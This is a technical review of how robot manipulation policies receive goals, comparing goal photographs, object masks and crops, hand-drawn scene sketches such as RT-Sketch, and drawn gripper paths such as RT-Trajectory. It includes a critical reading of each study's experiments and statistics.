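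A video shows both the motion and the finished scene, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain the low success rate. The difficulty was working out the task from the pictures. At first, the video network tended to rely too much on the initial arrangement of the objects. The researchers reduced this by also training it to predict the numbers that represent the matching sentence. Language also had an advantage because the sentence encoder had already been trained on a large amount of text.

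Ghosh and colleagues compared sentences with actual goal images, using Octo on a WidowX, a small tabletop arm. They report a "25% higher success rate" with goal images, but don't make clear whether this is a gain in percentage points or a relative one. If sentences had succeeded half the time, goal images would have succeeded 75% of the time on the first reading and 62.5% on the second.

They also give two explanations: goal images contain more information about how to do the task, or too few of the training examples had sentences. If the second is right, the result mainly reflects Octo's data, and training on more examples with sentences would narrow the gap.

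The two experiments are compatible. A picture of the scene in front of the robot is much easier to use than a video of a stranger's kitchen, and Octo had learned from goal images in every dataset. Neither result shows that one format is better in general.

### How a policy compares two pictures

RT-Goal-Image takes a goal image as input alongside the camera images, just as RT-Sketch does with a drawing. Octo turns the goal and camera images into tokens for its Transformer. In both designs, the network learns from demonstrations which pairs of goal and camera images go with which actions. Neither design has a step that subtracts one image from the other or lists the objects that have moved.

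Subtracting one image from the other would work badly. In an image of 300 by 300 pixels, an apple 20 pixels wide and tall covers about 400 of the 90,000 pixels. Moving it changes at most 800 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, while switching on a lamp can change nearly all of them.

A network can learn to ignore differences in lighting, but only if its training data includes current and goal images that are lit differently. Goal images taken from the same recording as the current image rarely provide such examples. The two images are seconds apart, so they usually share the same lighting, background and untouched objects. Sundaresan and colleagues accordingly list changes in lighting, object appearance and background texture among the things that disrupt policies with goal images.

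A policy may even depend on the shared background. *Attacca* (2026) addresses this in a video game, where the goal image shows something to find, such as a cow, rather than a finished scene. If the image comes from the same game world as the recording, the policy can match the terrain without recognising the cow. *Attacca* therefore takes its training goals from a different world, so that the terrain doesn't help.

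They then tested two tasks with four goal images that had different backgrounds, for 50 episodes each. Attacca succeeded in 68 to 96% of episodes, compared with 8 to 28% for a fine-tuned version of another system, ROCKET-2. The two systems may also differ in other ways, so the choice of training images may not explain the whole gap.

The robot's arm is another problem. If the user arranges the table by hand and photographs it, the arm may be missing or in a different pose, which could be the largest difference between the starting image and the goal image. *Flow as Flow* predicts the gripper's path from these two images and assumes that the gripper is visible in both.

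The arm's appearance seems to matter little. *Shadow* (2025) replaced the robot in the camera images with a plain silhouette and found no significant change in success in simulation or on real robots. But the silhouette still shows the arm's pose, and the study altered camera images, not goal images.

A goal photograph does not indicate which differences from the current scene matter most, even when nothing irrelevant has changed. Sundaresan and colleagues tested robots on standing cans and bottles upright. RT-Goal-Image, which received a photograph, tended to move them to the right place and then stop without standing them up. Its average position error was 4.2 pixels, compared with 7.8 for RT-1, which received a sentence and did stand them up. The word "upright" identifies the difference that matters, which a photograph shows alongside several others.

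### Restoring details that do not matter

Labels taken from recordings also explain why a policy might try to restore irrelevant details. When the last frame is the goal, any object that is out of place in an earlier frame must have moved later in the recording, nearly always because the robot moved it. The training data therefore contain almost no examples of a misplaced object that the demonstrator left alone. A policy can fit these data well by learning to move every object that doesn't match the goal image, including a mug that is irrelevant to the task.

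Bui and colleagues suspected this kind of problem in their pushing experiments. They trained one policy with goal images and another with two points that the user clicks on the camera image, plus a label for the type of task. Both policies learned from the same 550 demonstrations with small rectangular blocks. The rows for one block, two blocks and a single cluster are based on 20 trials each, and the other rows on ten each.

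| Task | Blocks on the table | Goal image | Two points and a task label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a chosen spot | 1 | 60% | 85% |
| Push a block to a chosen spot | 3 | 40% | 70% |
| Push a block to a chosen spot | 5 | 30% | 50% |
| Push two blocks together | 2 | 60% | 70% |
| Push two blocks together | 3 | 40% | 70% |
| Push two blocks together | 5 | 40% | 70% |
| Separate a block from its neighbours | 3, in one cluster | 30% | 65% |
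| Separate a block from its neighbours | 6, in two clusters | 40% | 50% |

The researchers suggest that the policy is too sensitive to details of the goal image. An operator produces the image by performing the task, and can easily nudge neighbouring blocks by accident. The policy may then try to reproduce those nudges instead of doing the main task.

This is plausible for the crowded tables, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the goal-image policy still trailed by 25 percentage points with a single block and no neighbours to nudge. The task label may have helped the other policy, since the goal-image policy had to infer from the picture what kind of push to make. Photographing the same goals with every neighbour back in its original place would directly test the effect of the nudged neighbours, but the paper reports no such test.

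Restoring details from a goal image can do damage if the scene has changed for a good reason. Suppose a photograph taken before breakfast shows an empty mug by the sink, and the mug is now full of coffee and next to somebody's laptop. A policy that tries to match the photograph may carry the coffee across the laptop, or try to clear away a phone that wasn't there earlier. RT-Goal-Image's repeated attempts at an exact match could knock things off the table even when it was working on the right object.

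### Masked, cropped and object-only goals

One remedy is to remove the irrelevant parts of the picture, but the policy needs some way to tell which parts those are. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) requires a good encoding of a goal to keep enough information for choosing the best possible action and to discard whatever has no bearing on reaching the goal. Such an encoding would discard the lamplight but keep the mug, because the mug's position is part of the goal if the goal is the whole photographed scene. The mug is irrelevant only because of what the user intends, which the photograph doesn't show.

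*VARP* (2026), a system for rearranging objects, keeps both full images but singles out one object at a time. In a first pass, the network compares the images and chooses an object to pick up. In a second pass, it receives a map that marks this object and scores each cell of the workspace as a place to put it. The map keeps the second decision focused on one object, but VARP does not solve the mug problem, because the network chooses the object itself and could still choose the mug.

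Other systems give the policy only a picture of the relevant object. In *What Matters, When?* (2026), the policy receives a small crop showing the object to pick up, then one showing the container to put it in. A separate predictor decides when to switch. On real robots with a mixture of distractors, a standard policy called ACT failed every time, while the version given crops succeeded in 13 of 20 trials in one test and 12 of 20 in another. Changing the crop could also redirect the arm to a different target, which shows that the policy was using the crop. The experiment didn't compare crops with photographs of the whole scene.

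A crop shows what the object looks like, but not where it is. *Object-Centric Conditioning for Visuomotor Flow Matching* (2026) tested these two kinds of information separately on a box-closing task with 99 demonstrations. Giving the policy the object's identity made it more robust to changes in appearance, but the best version received both the identity and a position in the image.

*Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a goal input that shows where the target object is but not what it looks like. The policy receives the camera image and a mask, a black-and-white picture of the same size in which a filled box covers the target. The user names the object, and an object detector draws a new box at every step, so the box moves and grows as the arm approaches. The mask looks much the same for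 a banana as for a toy duck, which should help the policy with objects it has never seen.

The researchers trained simulated arms by trial and error to reach for 15 objects, with five more held back for testing. With masks, the gripper came within 10 cm of the target in 99.9% of trials, for both familiar and new objects. With the target's exact 3D position, which a real robot would not normally have, it succeeded in about 99%. Policies that received a close-up photograph of the target learned poorly. In this test, the boxes came from the simulator and were always correct.

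A policy trained in simulation and run on a real arm with the Grounding DINO detector came within 15 cm of the target in 96% of trials with familiar objects and 92% with new ones. The researchers also used Grounding DINO to train a different arm from scratch, with a reward that depended on the size of the detected box. The detector often marked things that were not the target, so the arm learned to pursue these false boxes and failed to reach the objects. It learned the task when they used another detector, Detic.

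These tests mostly measure reaching, where a box helps most. A box around a cup does not show that the gripper should take it by the handle, or where the cup should go afterwards. The method removes the irrelevant parts of a goal image, but also the arrangement of objects, which was the main reason to use a photograph. *Interleave-VLA* (2025) places pictures inside a written instruction, so a picture can identify the cup while the words describe what to do with it.

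## Hand-drawn sketches of the finished scene

A drawing can show a whole arrangement of objects, which a mask around one object cannot, and it can leave out irrelevant details such as the lamplight, the crumbs and the mug. Like a sentence, it doesn't require anyone to arrange the finished scene first. Training data is hard to get because robot recordings do not come with drawings.

For RT-Sketch, Sundaresan and colleagues used a network to turn the last frame of each demonstration into a drawing, and the policy learned from these drawings. They decided against having an image generator turn the user's drawing into a realistic picture for an ordinary goal-image policy, because generated pictures may contain invented objects and are unlikely to match the style of the robot's camera images.

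### From 500 drawings to 80,000

The researchers produced the training labels as follows.

1. They picked 500 last frames at random from the RT-1 demonstrations. One person traced each frame with a stylus, in black lines on white. The drawings include the tabletop, the drawers and the relevant objects, but not the robot's arm.
2. They took an image-to-sketch network that another group had trained on 1,000 stock photographs of objects, people and animals, each with five outline drawings by crowd workers.
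3. They trained this network further on the 500 robot pictures and their drawings.
4. They ran it on the last frames of about 80,000 demonstrations and stored each result as that demonstration's goal.

This is hindsight relabelling with a drawing step added. The 500 drawings were worth the effort. Sundaresan and colleagues show on their project page that without them, the network's sketches of a green crisp packet and a white bowl looked very similar.

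They also tried CLIPasso and CLIPascene, two methods that draw more attractive pictures. Both optimise each drawing separately, which takes minutes per drawing. Even at one minute each, 80,000 frames would take about 56 days on one computer. The drawings also contain many overlapping strokes for surface texture, which a user would find tedious to draw.

### Scoring a drawing when several would be right

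The image-to-sketch network is a conditional generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a photograph into a sketch. The discriminator receives a photograph and a sketch and estimates whether a person or the generator drew the sketch. The generator is trained to produce sketches that the discriminator misclassifies as human-drawn. A second loss term compares the generated sketch with the human drawings pixel by pixel, which keeps the lines in the right place.

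For a photograph oᵢ with Lᵢ human drawings gᵢ⁽¹⁾, gᵢ⁽²⁾ and so on, the loss is

ℒ = (λ / Lᵢ) Σₖ ℒ_cGAN(oᵢ, gᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾) + minₖ ℒ₁(oᵢ, gᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾)

where ℒ_cGAN is the adversarial term, λ is its weight, and ℒ₁ is the pixel difference between the generator's sketch and human drawing k. The adversarial term is an average over all the drawings of a photograph, but the pixel term counts only the drawing that the generated sketch matches best.

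The minimum matters because people draw the same thing differently. Suppose five people each outline a cup with 100 black pixels, and their lines lie a pixel or two apart, so that no two drawings overlap. If the generator reproduces the first drawing perfectly, its output differs from that drawing by 0 pixels and from each of the other four by 200 (100 missing and 100 extra), for an average of 160. A blank sheet differs from every drawing by only 100 pixels, so it would score better than the perfect reproduction if the differences were averaged. With the minimum, the reproduction scores 0 and the blank sheet 100.

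Each robot picture has only one drawing, though, so taking the minimum has no effect. Any tolerance for different ways of drawing must therefore come from the earlier training on stock photographs. Training on the 500 drawings of robot pictures then shifts the network towards one person's style.

### What the policy receives

A policy trained only on neat line drawings might fail on anything else. For each training example, a program therefore chose at random among the line sketch, the sketch with colour from a blurred copy of the photograph, an edge-detected version of the photograph, and the photograph itself. It also varied the line thickness and distorted the perspective.

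The researchers replaced RT-1's sentence input with the chosen picture, which enters the image network along with the camera images. They trained the resulting policy from scratch. RT-Goal-Image has the same design but was trained only on photographs.

The comparison is slightly unfair because RT-Sketch trained on several versions of each finished scene and RT-Goal-Image trained on only one. Some of RT-Sketch's robustness may come from this variety rather than the sketches themselves. Testing a goal-image policy trained on recoloured and distorted photographs would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers did not include one.

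### Ordinary tasks

The main test covered six skills with 15 scenarios each, so the three policies made 270 runs. Every scenario had photographs of the starting and finished scenes, a sentence and a sketch. Before each run, an operator arranged the objects to match the starting photograph.

The researchers measured precision by having a person watch the video, pause it when the scene best matched the goal, and mark the centre of the moved object. The error is the distance in pixels from this mark to the object's centre in the goal photograph.

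They also asked 62 volunteers to rate the videos. Between 8 and 12 volunteers rated each skill, without knowing which policy they were watching. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the robot had achieved "semantic alignment" with the goal, judged against the sentence, and "spatial alignment", judged against a picture of the goal.

The table shows the pixel errors from the March 2024 preprint, and the number of runs out of 15 in which the robot retried excessively. The last two rows are harder tests, with extra objects in the scene or with ambiguous sentences.

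| Test | Error: RT-1 | Error: RT-Sketch | Error: RT-Goal-Image | Retrying: RT-1 | Retrying: RT-Sketch | Retrying: RT-Goal-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move X near Y | 5.43 | 3.49 | 3.89 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Pick X from a drawer | 5.69 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Open a drawer | 4.51 | 3.34 | 4.98 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Close a drawer | 2.69 | 3.02 | 3.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Knock X over | 7.39 | 5.36 | 5.63 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
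| Place X upright | 7.84 | 5.08 | 4.18 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Extra objects | – | 4.78 | 7.95 | – | 2 | 10 |
| Ambiguous sentences | 8.03 | 4.45 | – | 6 | 2 | – |

On the six ordinary skills, RT-Sketch was about as precise as RT-Goal-Image. RT-1 had the largest error on four of the six, but the comparison is partly unfair because the sentences it was given did not specify an exact spot.

The bigger difference between sketches and photographs is how often the robot retries. RT-Goal-Image retried in 20 of 90 ordinary runs, RT-Sketch in 5 and RT-1 in 1. Retrying can undo a good result, but the pixel error doesn't reflect this because it is measured at the best moment of the run. A robot that puts an apple in exactly the right place and then knocks it onto the floor can still have an error of zero.

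The ratings were also similar across policies, mostly between "agree" and "strongly agree". In a revised version of the paper, Sundaresan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in semantic alignment on five of the six skills, or in spatial alignment on four. They take this to confirm that sketches work as well as the other formats. The tests don't prove that the formats are equivalent, but the similar pixel errors also suggest that they are. "Place upright" was the clear exception.

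### Cans in the right place, on their side

In the "place upright" scenarios, RT-Sketch tended to move the can or bottle to the right spot and stop, leaving it lying down. RT-1 usually did the task and stood the object up, but somewhere else. RT-Sketch had the lower pixel error even though it usually failed the task.

The error depends only on the position of the object's centre. A typical drinks can is about 12 cm tall and 7 cm wide, so standing it up raises its centre by only 2.5 cm, from 3.5 cm above the table to 6 cm. A policy can therefore fail to stand the can up, which is the whole point of the task, and add very little to its error.

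The failure did show in the human ratings. Volunteers judging against the sentence rated RT-Sketch far below RT-1 for semantic alignment on "place upright", the largest gap between the two on any ordinary skill. Pixel error alone would have made the skill look like one of RT-Sketch's successes.

The robot seems to have misread the goal rather than failed to carry it out. It ended the run with the can on its side, as if it had met the goal, rather than struggling to lift the can and dropping it. The demonstrations were also sufficient for learning the movement, since RT-1 learned it from them. However, the tests can't rule out that RT-Sketch had also failed to learn the movement.

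Sundaresan and colleagues suspect that the generated sketches are the cause. The sketches sometimes distort the shapes of objects, so the policy may have learned to pay little attention to orientation. But RT-Goal-Image received sharp photographs and made the same mistake, so poor sketches can't be the whole explanation. Both policies also used orientation to some extent, since they knocked cans over when the goal showed a can on its side. However, knocking a can over takes only a push and may need much less information from the goal than standing it up does.

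Sundaresan and colleagues also trained a version of the policy that takes a sentence and a sketch together. Given "place the pepsi can upright" and a drawing, it stood the can up in the right place. Given only the sentence, it put the can in the wrong place, and given only the drawing, it left the can on its side. They describe these runs as initial demonstrations, which show that the combination can work but not how often it does.

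### Extra objects on the table

For the distractor test, the researchers reused the 15 "move X near Y" scenarios and put five to nine extra objects on the table. RT-Sketch's error rose from 3.49 to 4.78 pixels, and RT-Goal-Image's from 3.89 to 7.95. RT-Goal-Image often picked up the wrong object, put it down and picked it up again. In one run it took a blue Pepsi can instead of the blue crisp packet it should have moved.

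RT-Sketch also received higher ratings than RT-Goal-Image, scoring 1.5 times as high for semantic alignment and 1.63 times as high for spatial alignment. Such ratios are hard to interpret because they depend on where the scale starts. For example, average ratings of 2 and 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 give a ratio of 2.7, but the same answers on a scale from 0 to 6 give averages of 1 and 4.4, and a ratio of 4.4.

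The statistical test also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It counts the pairs of observations in which one policy outscored the other. With 15 runs per policy, there are at most 15 × 15 = 225 such pairs, yet the reported count for spatial alignment is 22,233. The test must have treated every volunteer's rating as a separate observation, although ratings of the same video are not independent.

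Even so, the advantage is probably real. If the spread reported with the pixel errors is a standard deviation, the 3.17-pixel gap is more than three times its standard error, even with only 15 runs per policy. Without the extra objects, the gap is less than one standard error.

The reason photographs did so badly is less clear. An operator added the extra objects after setting up the stored scene, so the goal photographs presumably show a table without them. If so, RT-Goal-Image had to match a picture without these objects, which it could do by removing them. But mistaking one blue object for another looks more like a recognition error in an unfamiliar scene. Repeating the test with photographs that include the extra objects would show how much of the error comes from the mismatch.

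### What a missing object means

The sketches did not show the extra objects either, and RT-Sketch mostly left them alone. This is what the user wanted in the test, but another user might leave a mug out of a drawing because they want it removed.

In the tabletop example with 100 cells, the sketch showed the apple and the oranges but not the mug. The sketch alone doesn't make clear whether the user wanted the robot to ignore the mug, which could then be in any of the 97 free cells, or remove it from the table.

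Sundaresan and colleagues settle the matter with a set of assumptions about what users draw:

- The sketch shows the edges of the table, the drawer handles and every object that matters for the task, clearly enough to recognise them.
- It has at least black outlines, and colour is optional. The lines need not match the camera image exactly.
- It contains nothing that is absent from the finished scene, such as invented objects, scribbles or written notes.
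- It may leave out details that do not matter for the task.

Under these assumptions, leaving an object out of the sketch means "ignore it", and the user has no good way to say "remove it". Crossing out the mug would count as a scribble, and writing "no mug" in the margin would count as a note. The user could draw the mug in its new place, but only if that place is in view. A sentence such as "clear away everything that isn't in the drawing" would work for a policy that takes both sketches and language and has learned what such a sentence means.

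It is not obvious how RT-Sketch came to follow this rule. The image-to-sketch network receives only the last frame, not the instruction, so it can leave things out because of how they look but not because they are irrelevant to the task. The training scenes contained no distractors, so the policy was not trained to ignore them.

The policy did have practice with one missing object, the robot's arm. The arm is usually visible in the last frame, but the hand-made drawings leave it out, and the policy had to learn from line sketches like these that a missing arm requires no action. It may have applied the same rule to other objects. Or the generated sketches may sometimes have lost objects or parts of them, and the policy learned to ignore some gaps.

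Sundaresan and colleagues also suggest that flaws in the generated sketches explain why RT-Sketch sometimes moved the wrong object to the right place. Some of these sketches contained invented details or lacked real ones. A policy trained on them learns to tolerate small mismatches between objects and their drawings, so it may accept an orange where the sketch shows something else.

Plain outlines make this kind of error more likely, since an apple and an orange look much the same without colour. This ambiguity can also be useful, as in one distractor scenario where any of several pieces of fruit would have been acceptable. A rough round outline conveys that better than a photograph of a particular apple.

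### Ambiguous sentences

The comparison between RT-Sketch and RT-1 used 15 scenarios with three kinds of difficult instruction. Some did not specify which object was meant, such as "move apple near orange" with several oranges on the table. Others used words that RT-1 had not learned, such as "move left apple near orange". The hardest were abstract, such as "complete the rainbow". RT-Sketch's error was 4.45 pixels, and RT-1's was 8.03.

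The ratings favoured RT-Sketch even more strongly than in the distractor test. Its scores were 2.39 times as high as RT-1's for semantic alignment and 2.79 times as high for spatial alignment in the preprint, and 2.33 and 2.71 times as high in the revised version.

RT-1 often picked up an object mentioned in the instruction but didn't complete the rest of the task. When the researchers asked it to move a crisp packet to the left, where there was already a pile, it tried to open a drawer.

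These three kinds of instruction test different things. With several oranges on the table, the sentence does not identify the right one, so a format that shows it has an advantage. "Left apple" is clear to a person. RT-1 failed on it because its training instructions did not contain such words, which is a limitation of RT-1 rather than of language. "Complete the rainbow" falls between these cases because it requires knowledge that RT-1 could not have learned from its short kitchen commands but that a VLM probably has.

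RT-1 dates from 2022, and a current VLA might close part of the gap on the second and third kinds of instruction, though not necessarily all of it. Even π0.5 usually missed the left cup in Fang and colleagues' three-cup test. The published averages combine all three kinds, so they don't show how much of RT-Sketch's lead would remain against a policy that responds correctly to "left".

### Rough drawings and other people's drawings

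To find out how much detail a sketch needs, the researchers gave RT-Sketch four kinds of goal picture: freehand drawings, traced line drawings, traced drawings with colour, and edge-detected photographs. They tried each kind five times on "move near" and five times on "open drawer".

Traced line drawings received ratings close to 7. Colour and edge detection did not significantly improve the ratings, so a simple outline was enough for these two tasks. Free-hand drawings averaged about 4, significantly worse than every other kind.

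Free-hand drawings often have the wrong perspective and sizes. The robot could tell from such a drawing that it should open a drawer, but it sometimes chose the wrong one. In the toy example, a sketch that was off by one cell still narrowed down the apple's position a good deal, but when drawers are stacked, the same kind of error can change which drawer the sketch appears to show.

One person had drawn all the robot pictures for the image-to-sketch network, so the policy could have depended on that person's style. Six people whose drawings were not in the training data then traced five goal photographs each. Sundaresan and colleagues ran RT-Sketch once with each of the 30 sketches and asked 22 people to rate the results. The ratings were about as good as with the original sketches, and no one's drawings did noticeably worse than the others'.

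But tracing removes much of the variation between people's drawings, because six people who follow the same edges will produce similar lines whether or not they can draw. Freehand sketches by the same six people would have been a harder test.

A more basic problem is that the volunteers, and the person who drew the line sketches for the main tests, traced photographs of the finished scene. A user who has such a photograph doesn't need a sketch policy, except perhaps to remove irrelevant detail. The researchers argue that drawing over a picture is realistic because the robot's current camera image is always available. A user could trace the table and drawers from that image, since they stay where they are, but would have to draw the moved objects in their new positions by eye, which makes their size and perspective less accurate than tracing would.

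Drawings of this kind would probably get ratings between those of the traced and the free-hand ones, a wide range from about 4 to almost 7. The tests therefore show that RT-Sketch can follow a good drawing, but not how well it works with the drawings people would make in practice.

### An earlier result in favour of photographs

Two years before RT-Sketch, *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (Cui, Niekum and colleagues, 2022) tested whether general-purpose image networks, with no further training, could recognise when a robot had reached the goal in a drawing. The study didn't train a policy on drawings. It found that photographs of the robot's own scene worked much better than drawings.

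The user supplies two pictures, one of the situation before the task and one of the situation after it, such as a closed and an open microwave. The method compares this change with the change in the robot's camera images:

s = cos(ψ(xₜ) − ψ(x₀), ψ(g_f) − ψ(g₀))

Here ψ is the network, which turns a picture into a list of numbers. x₀ and xₜ are the robot's first and current images, and g₀ and g_f are the user's two pictures. The cosine is 1 if both changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Taking differences cancels much of what stays the same in a scene, such as the colour of the kitchen.

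The researchers used this score to rank the images from recordings of a simulated kitchen, then counted how many of the top 25 showed the task completed. The table gives the results with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

| Goal input | Recordings of one task | Recordings of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Images of the same scene | 90.8% | 77.3% |
| Photographs from the internet | 60.7% | 37.0% |
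| Drawings | 41.9% | 16.7% |
| Text | 9.8% | 0.0% |

With recordings of one task, random choice would have been right 11.4% of the time. Drawings did much better on average, but the results varied widely. CLIP found the right images 98% of the time for one cabinet door and 0% for another.

This does not contradict RT-Sketch, whose policy was trained on tens of thousands of pairs of robot images and sketches, while CLIP was trained on none. The drawings also came from a general collection and did not show the robot's kitchen, so it is fairer to compare them with the internet photographs than with the images of the same scene. Cui and colleagues note that their method suits tasks with a conspicuous visual change but not tasks that depend on an object's position, where a sketch has the greatest advantage over a sentence.

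Sundaresan and colleagues call their result "different and complementary", and point out that RT-Sketch outperformed a policy given goal images. It did so in the tests with extra objects, but the two were roughly equal on an uncluttered table. Together, the studies suggest that training can make up for most of what a drawing lacks compared with a photograph, and that drawings do clearly better only when the scene contains things the user doesn't care about.

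### Smaller datasets and other uses of drawings

The image-to-sketch network is useful for a large dataset but unnecessary for a small one. Sundaresan and colleagues later trained a policy of a different design on another arm, a Franka Panda, to set a table with plates and cutlery in various arrangements. They recorded 60 demonstrations and drew all the goals by hand in less than 15 minutes, about 15 seconds each. The robot set the table correctly in 10 of 15 trials. The failures they describe came from imprecise grasps, apparently not from misinterpreting the drawing.

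At the same pace, one person would need about 330 hours, or roughly two months of dull work, to draw goals for 80,000 demonstrations. Using the network avoids this work but produces some faulty labels.

On the same arm, they trained a policy for opening and closing drawers. It takes an arrow drawn over the current camera image instead of a full drawing. The arrow takes less than five seconds to draw and shows which drawer to move and in which direction, so it describes a movement more than a finished scene.

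Two later VLAs use drawings for purposes other than showing the finished scene. In *Interleave-VLA*, a sketch of an object can replace its name in the written instruction. The model was trained on 210,000 demonstrations in which cropped photographs replaced the names of objects, and the researchers report that it could also follow hand-drawn sketches without having trained on any. They did train it on sketches for three simulated tasks, so the results on those tasks don't show that it can follow sketches without such training.

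In *Action-Sketcher* (2026), the robot's own model, a VLA based on π0, makes the sketch. It describes the sketch in text, a program renders this description as an image, and the model receives the image along with the camera views before choosing its movements. Because the sketch is based on the model's interpretation of the user's request, it can misrepresent what the user intended.

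## Drawn paths for the gripper

A trajectory sketch gives the right result only if the movement the user draws works. But training labels are much easier to get for paths than for goal sketches. RT-Sketch needed hand drawings and a network to imitate them, whereas the RT-1 demonstrations already included the gripper's position at every moment, so an ordinary program could draw the paths.

### From a recorded movement to a drawing

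In the published version of *RT-Trajectory*, Gu, Kirmani and colleagues describe how a program draws the gripper's path from a demonstration. For each time step, the program converts the gripper's position in space to the pixel where the camera would see it. It then joins the pixels with straight lines on a blank image. This works only if the camera's position, angle and lens are known, and if the camera and the robot's base stay still during the demonstration.

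The colour of the line carries more information. At time step t of a demonstration with T steps, the red and green channels are

red = (t + 1) / T

green = (h_{t+1} − h_min) / (h_max − h_min)

where h is the gripper's height relative to the robot's base, and h_min and h_max are the two ends of the height scale. Red shows the direction of travel and the relative speed, since the colour changes faster along stretches where the gripper moved slowly. It doesn't show how long the whole movement took, because of the division by T.

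A green circle marks where the gripper grasps an object, and a blue circle marks where it lets go. The program detects grasps and releases by comparing the commanded position of the fingers with the measured one. If the fingers are told to close fully but stop partway, there must be something between them.

Suppose a level camera is 1.3 m above the floor, its image is 300 by 300 pixels and its focal length is 300 pixels. The gripper is straight ahead, 1 m away and 0.9 m above the floor, so it is 0.4 m below the camera. It appears in the middle column, in row 150 + 300 × 0.4 / 1 = 270, counting from the top. If this is step 14 of 60, the red value is 15/60 = 0.25. If the height scale runs from 0.5 m to 1.3 m, the green value is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

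Suppose the gripper rises by 10 cm. It is now 0.3 m below the camera, so it appears in row 150 + 300 × 0.3 / 1 = 240. If it had moved 33 cm further away at the same height instead, it would appear in row 150 + 300 × 0.4 / 1.33, which is also 240. The two movements would produce the same line without the green channel, which rises to 0.625 for the lifted gripper and stays at 0.5 for the more distant one. A pixel and a height together fix the position in space, except when the gripper is level with the camera, because it then appears in row 150 at any distance.

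The policy receives the drawing as three extra colour channels, stacked on the three channels of each camera image, so the drawing does not cover any of the scene. Because the weights for the new channels start at zero, the image network at first processes the camera images as it did before. It learns to use the drawing during training.

To give the robot a new task, the user drags a mouse over the current camera image and clicks where the gripper should close or open. The user can also enter heights for a few points, and the program fills in the heights between them.

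### Seven skills the robot had not practised

The training data covered eight skills, such as picking up an object or moving it near another. Gu and colleagues tested the policies on seven other skills, with new objects, containers and furniture. They compared policies that received paths, with or without height, against RT-1, RT-2 and a policy that received goal images.

| Skill | Scenes | Path with height | Path without height | Goal image | RT-1 | RT-2 |
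|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place fruit in a new container | 12 | 75% | 75% | 8% | 0% | 33% |
| Stand an object up and move it | 6 | 50% | 33% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Move an object within a drawer | 6 | 100% | 67% | 17% | 33% | 0% |
| Put a snack in a chosen slot of a drawer | 12 | 67% | 92% | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| Pick an object from a chair | 8 | 38% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
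| Turn a swivel chair | 10 | 70% | 0% | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| Overall | | 67% | 50% | 26% | 16.7% | 11.1% |

The paper reports 64 trials per policy, but the trials across its scenes add up to 58. Both average success rates for paths also fit 58 trials, with 39 and 29 successes. The gap between paths and sentences is so large that the uncertainty about the count hardly matters.

Gu and colleagues attribute the gap to how closely a new task resembles the training data in each format. "Fold towel from bottom right" is unlike any sentence in the training data, so a policy that takes sentences has few related examples to draw on. But the gripper's path for folding a towel looks much like the path for picking something up and putting it down elsewhere, and the training data contains thousands of those.

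To measure how new the movements were, they compared the robot's path in the tests with every path in the training data, using the Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other, if neither may turn back. Two parallel paths 3 cm apart, followed in the same direction, have a distance of 3 cm. A straight path 30 cm long and the same path in reverse have a distance of 30 cm, because the person and the dog start at opposite ends.

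Some of the new movements were similar to ones in the training data. For example, placing fruit in a tall bowl resembled certain demonstrations of moving one object near another. But for many of the new skills, even the closest training paths were further away than is usual within the training data. In one test, the gripper had to go down to pick up a bottle, while the closest training paths all came from closing a middle drawer and stopped too high. The policy still went all the way down, so it can do more than replay the nearest demonstration, although this measure of distance between paths ignores how the gripper turns and when it closes.

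### Height and the chair

A chair seat is at a different height from the counters and drawers in the training data. If the path doesn't include height, the policy has to estimate from the camera image how far down to reach, and demonstrations at other heights don't help it much. An error of a few centimetres is enough to miss the object. The robot picked up the object in three of the eight scenes when the paths included height, and in none when they didn't.

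Turning the swivel chair accounts for seven of the ten extra successes that came from adding height to the drawings. Gu and colleagues found that one path for turning the chair closely matched many demonstrations of moving objects on a counter. Without height, the policy may have treated the drawing as one of those tasks.

Height did not help on every task. On restocking a drawer, the policy without it succeeded in 11 of 12 scenes and the policy with it in 8. The difference could be chance, or the heights people entered may have been slightly off.

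The way the researchers chose the drawings also biased the comparison towards height. They tested paths on a separate policy that used height and kept the first path that worked. A drawing that succeeded only because of its height information would pass this test and then fail with the policy that did not receive height. The geometry clearly explains the chair result, but the overall gap of 17 percentage points is probably somewhat too large.

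### How much the person with the mouse contributes

The rehearsals matter even more when drawn paths are compared with language instructions. Before the test, a person had chosen where to grasp the object, which way to carry it and where to release it, and had usually seen a very similar policy succeed with that drawing. RT-1 and RT-2 were given an instruction and had to determine all three.

By a rough calculation, a drawing can convey more information than an instruction. Choosing one of the 542 instructions in the training data provides at most log₂ 542, or about 9 bits. A path with five bends, each placed in one of the image's 900 squares of 10 by 10 pixels, can provide 5 × log₂ 900, or about 49 bits. Many of those bits may not matter for the task, but some specify details that a policy has trouble determining in an unfamiliar scene.

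The goal-image policy is a better comparison, because each goal image was the last frame of the same rehearsal that supplied the drawing. The policy therefore usually had a picture of a successful result, from the same robot in the same scene, yet it succeeded only 26% of the time, which suggests that the route itself helps. But if every rehearsal in a scene failed, the researchers used the path and final image from the last failed attempt. A rough path from a failed attempt may still guide the arm well, whereas the final image shows the wrong goal.

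The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the drawn-path format from the benefit of human planning and rehearsal. It would help to test the first path an untrained user draws, and to let other users reword the sentence as many times as the people drawing could redraw the path.

Gu and colleagues present this trial and error as an advantage of the format. If the robot fails, the user can draw another path instead of collecting more demonstrations. For placing an object on a high shelf, for example, a path that rose above the shelf and then came down worked better. They also tested the robot in four rooms in two new buildings, where it opened a hinged cabinet door although it had trained only on sliding drawers. They say these successes needed "little to moderate" adjustment of the drawings, but they report no success rate.

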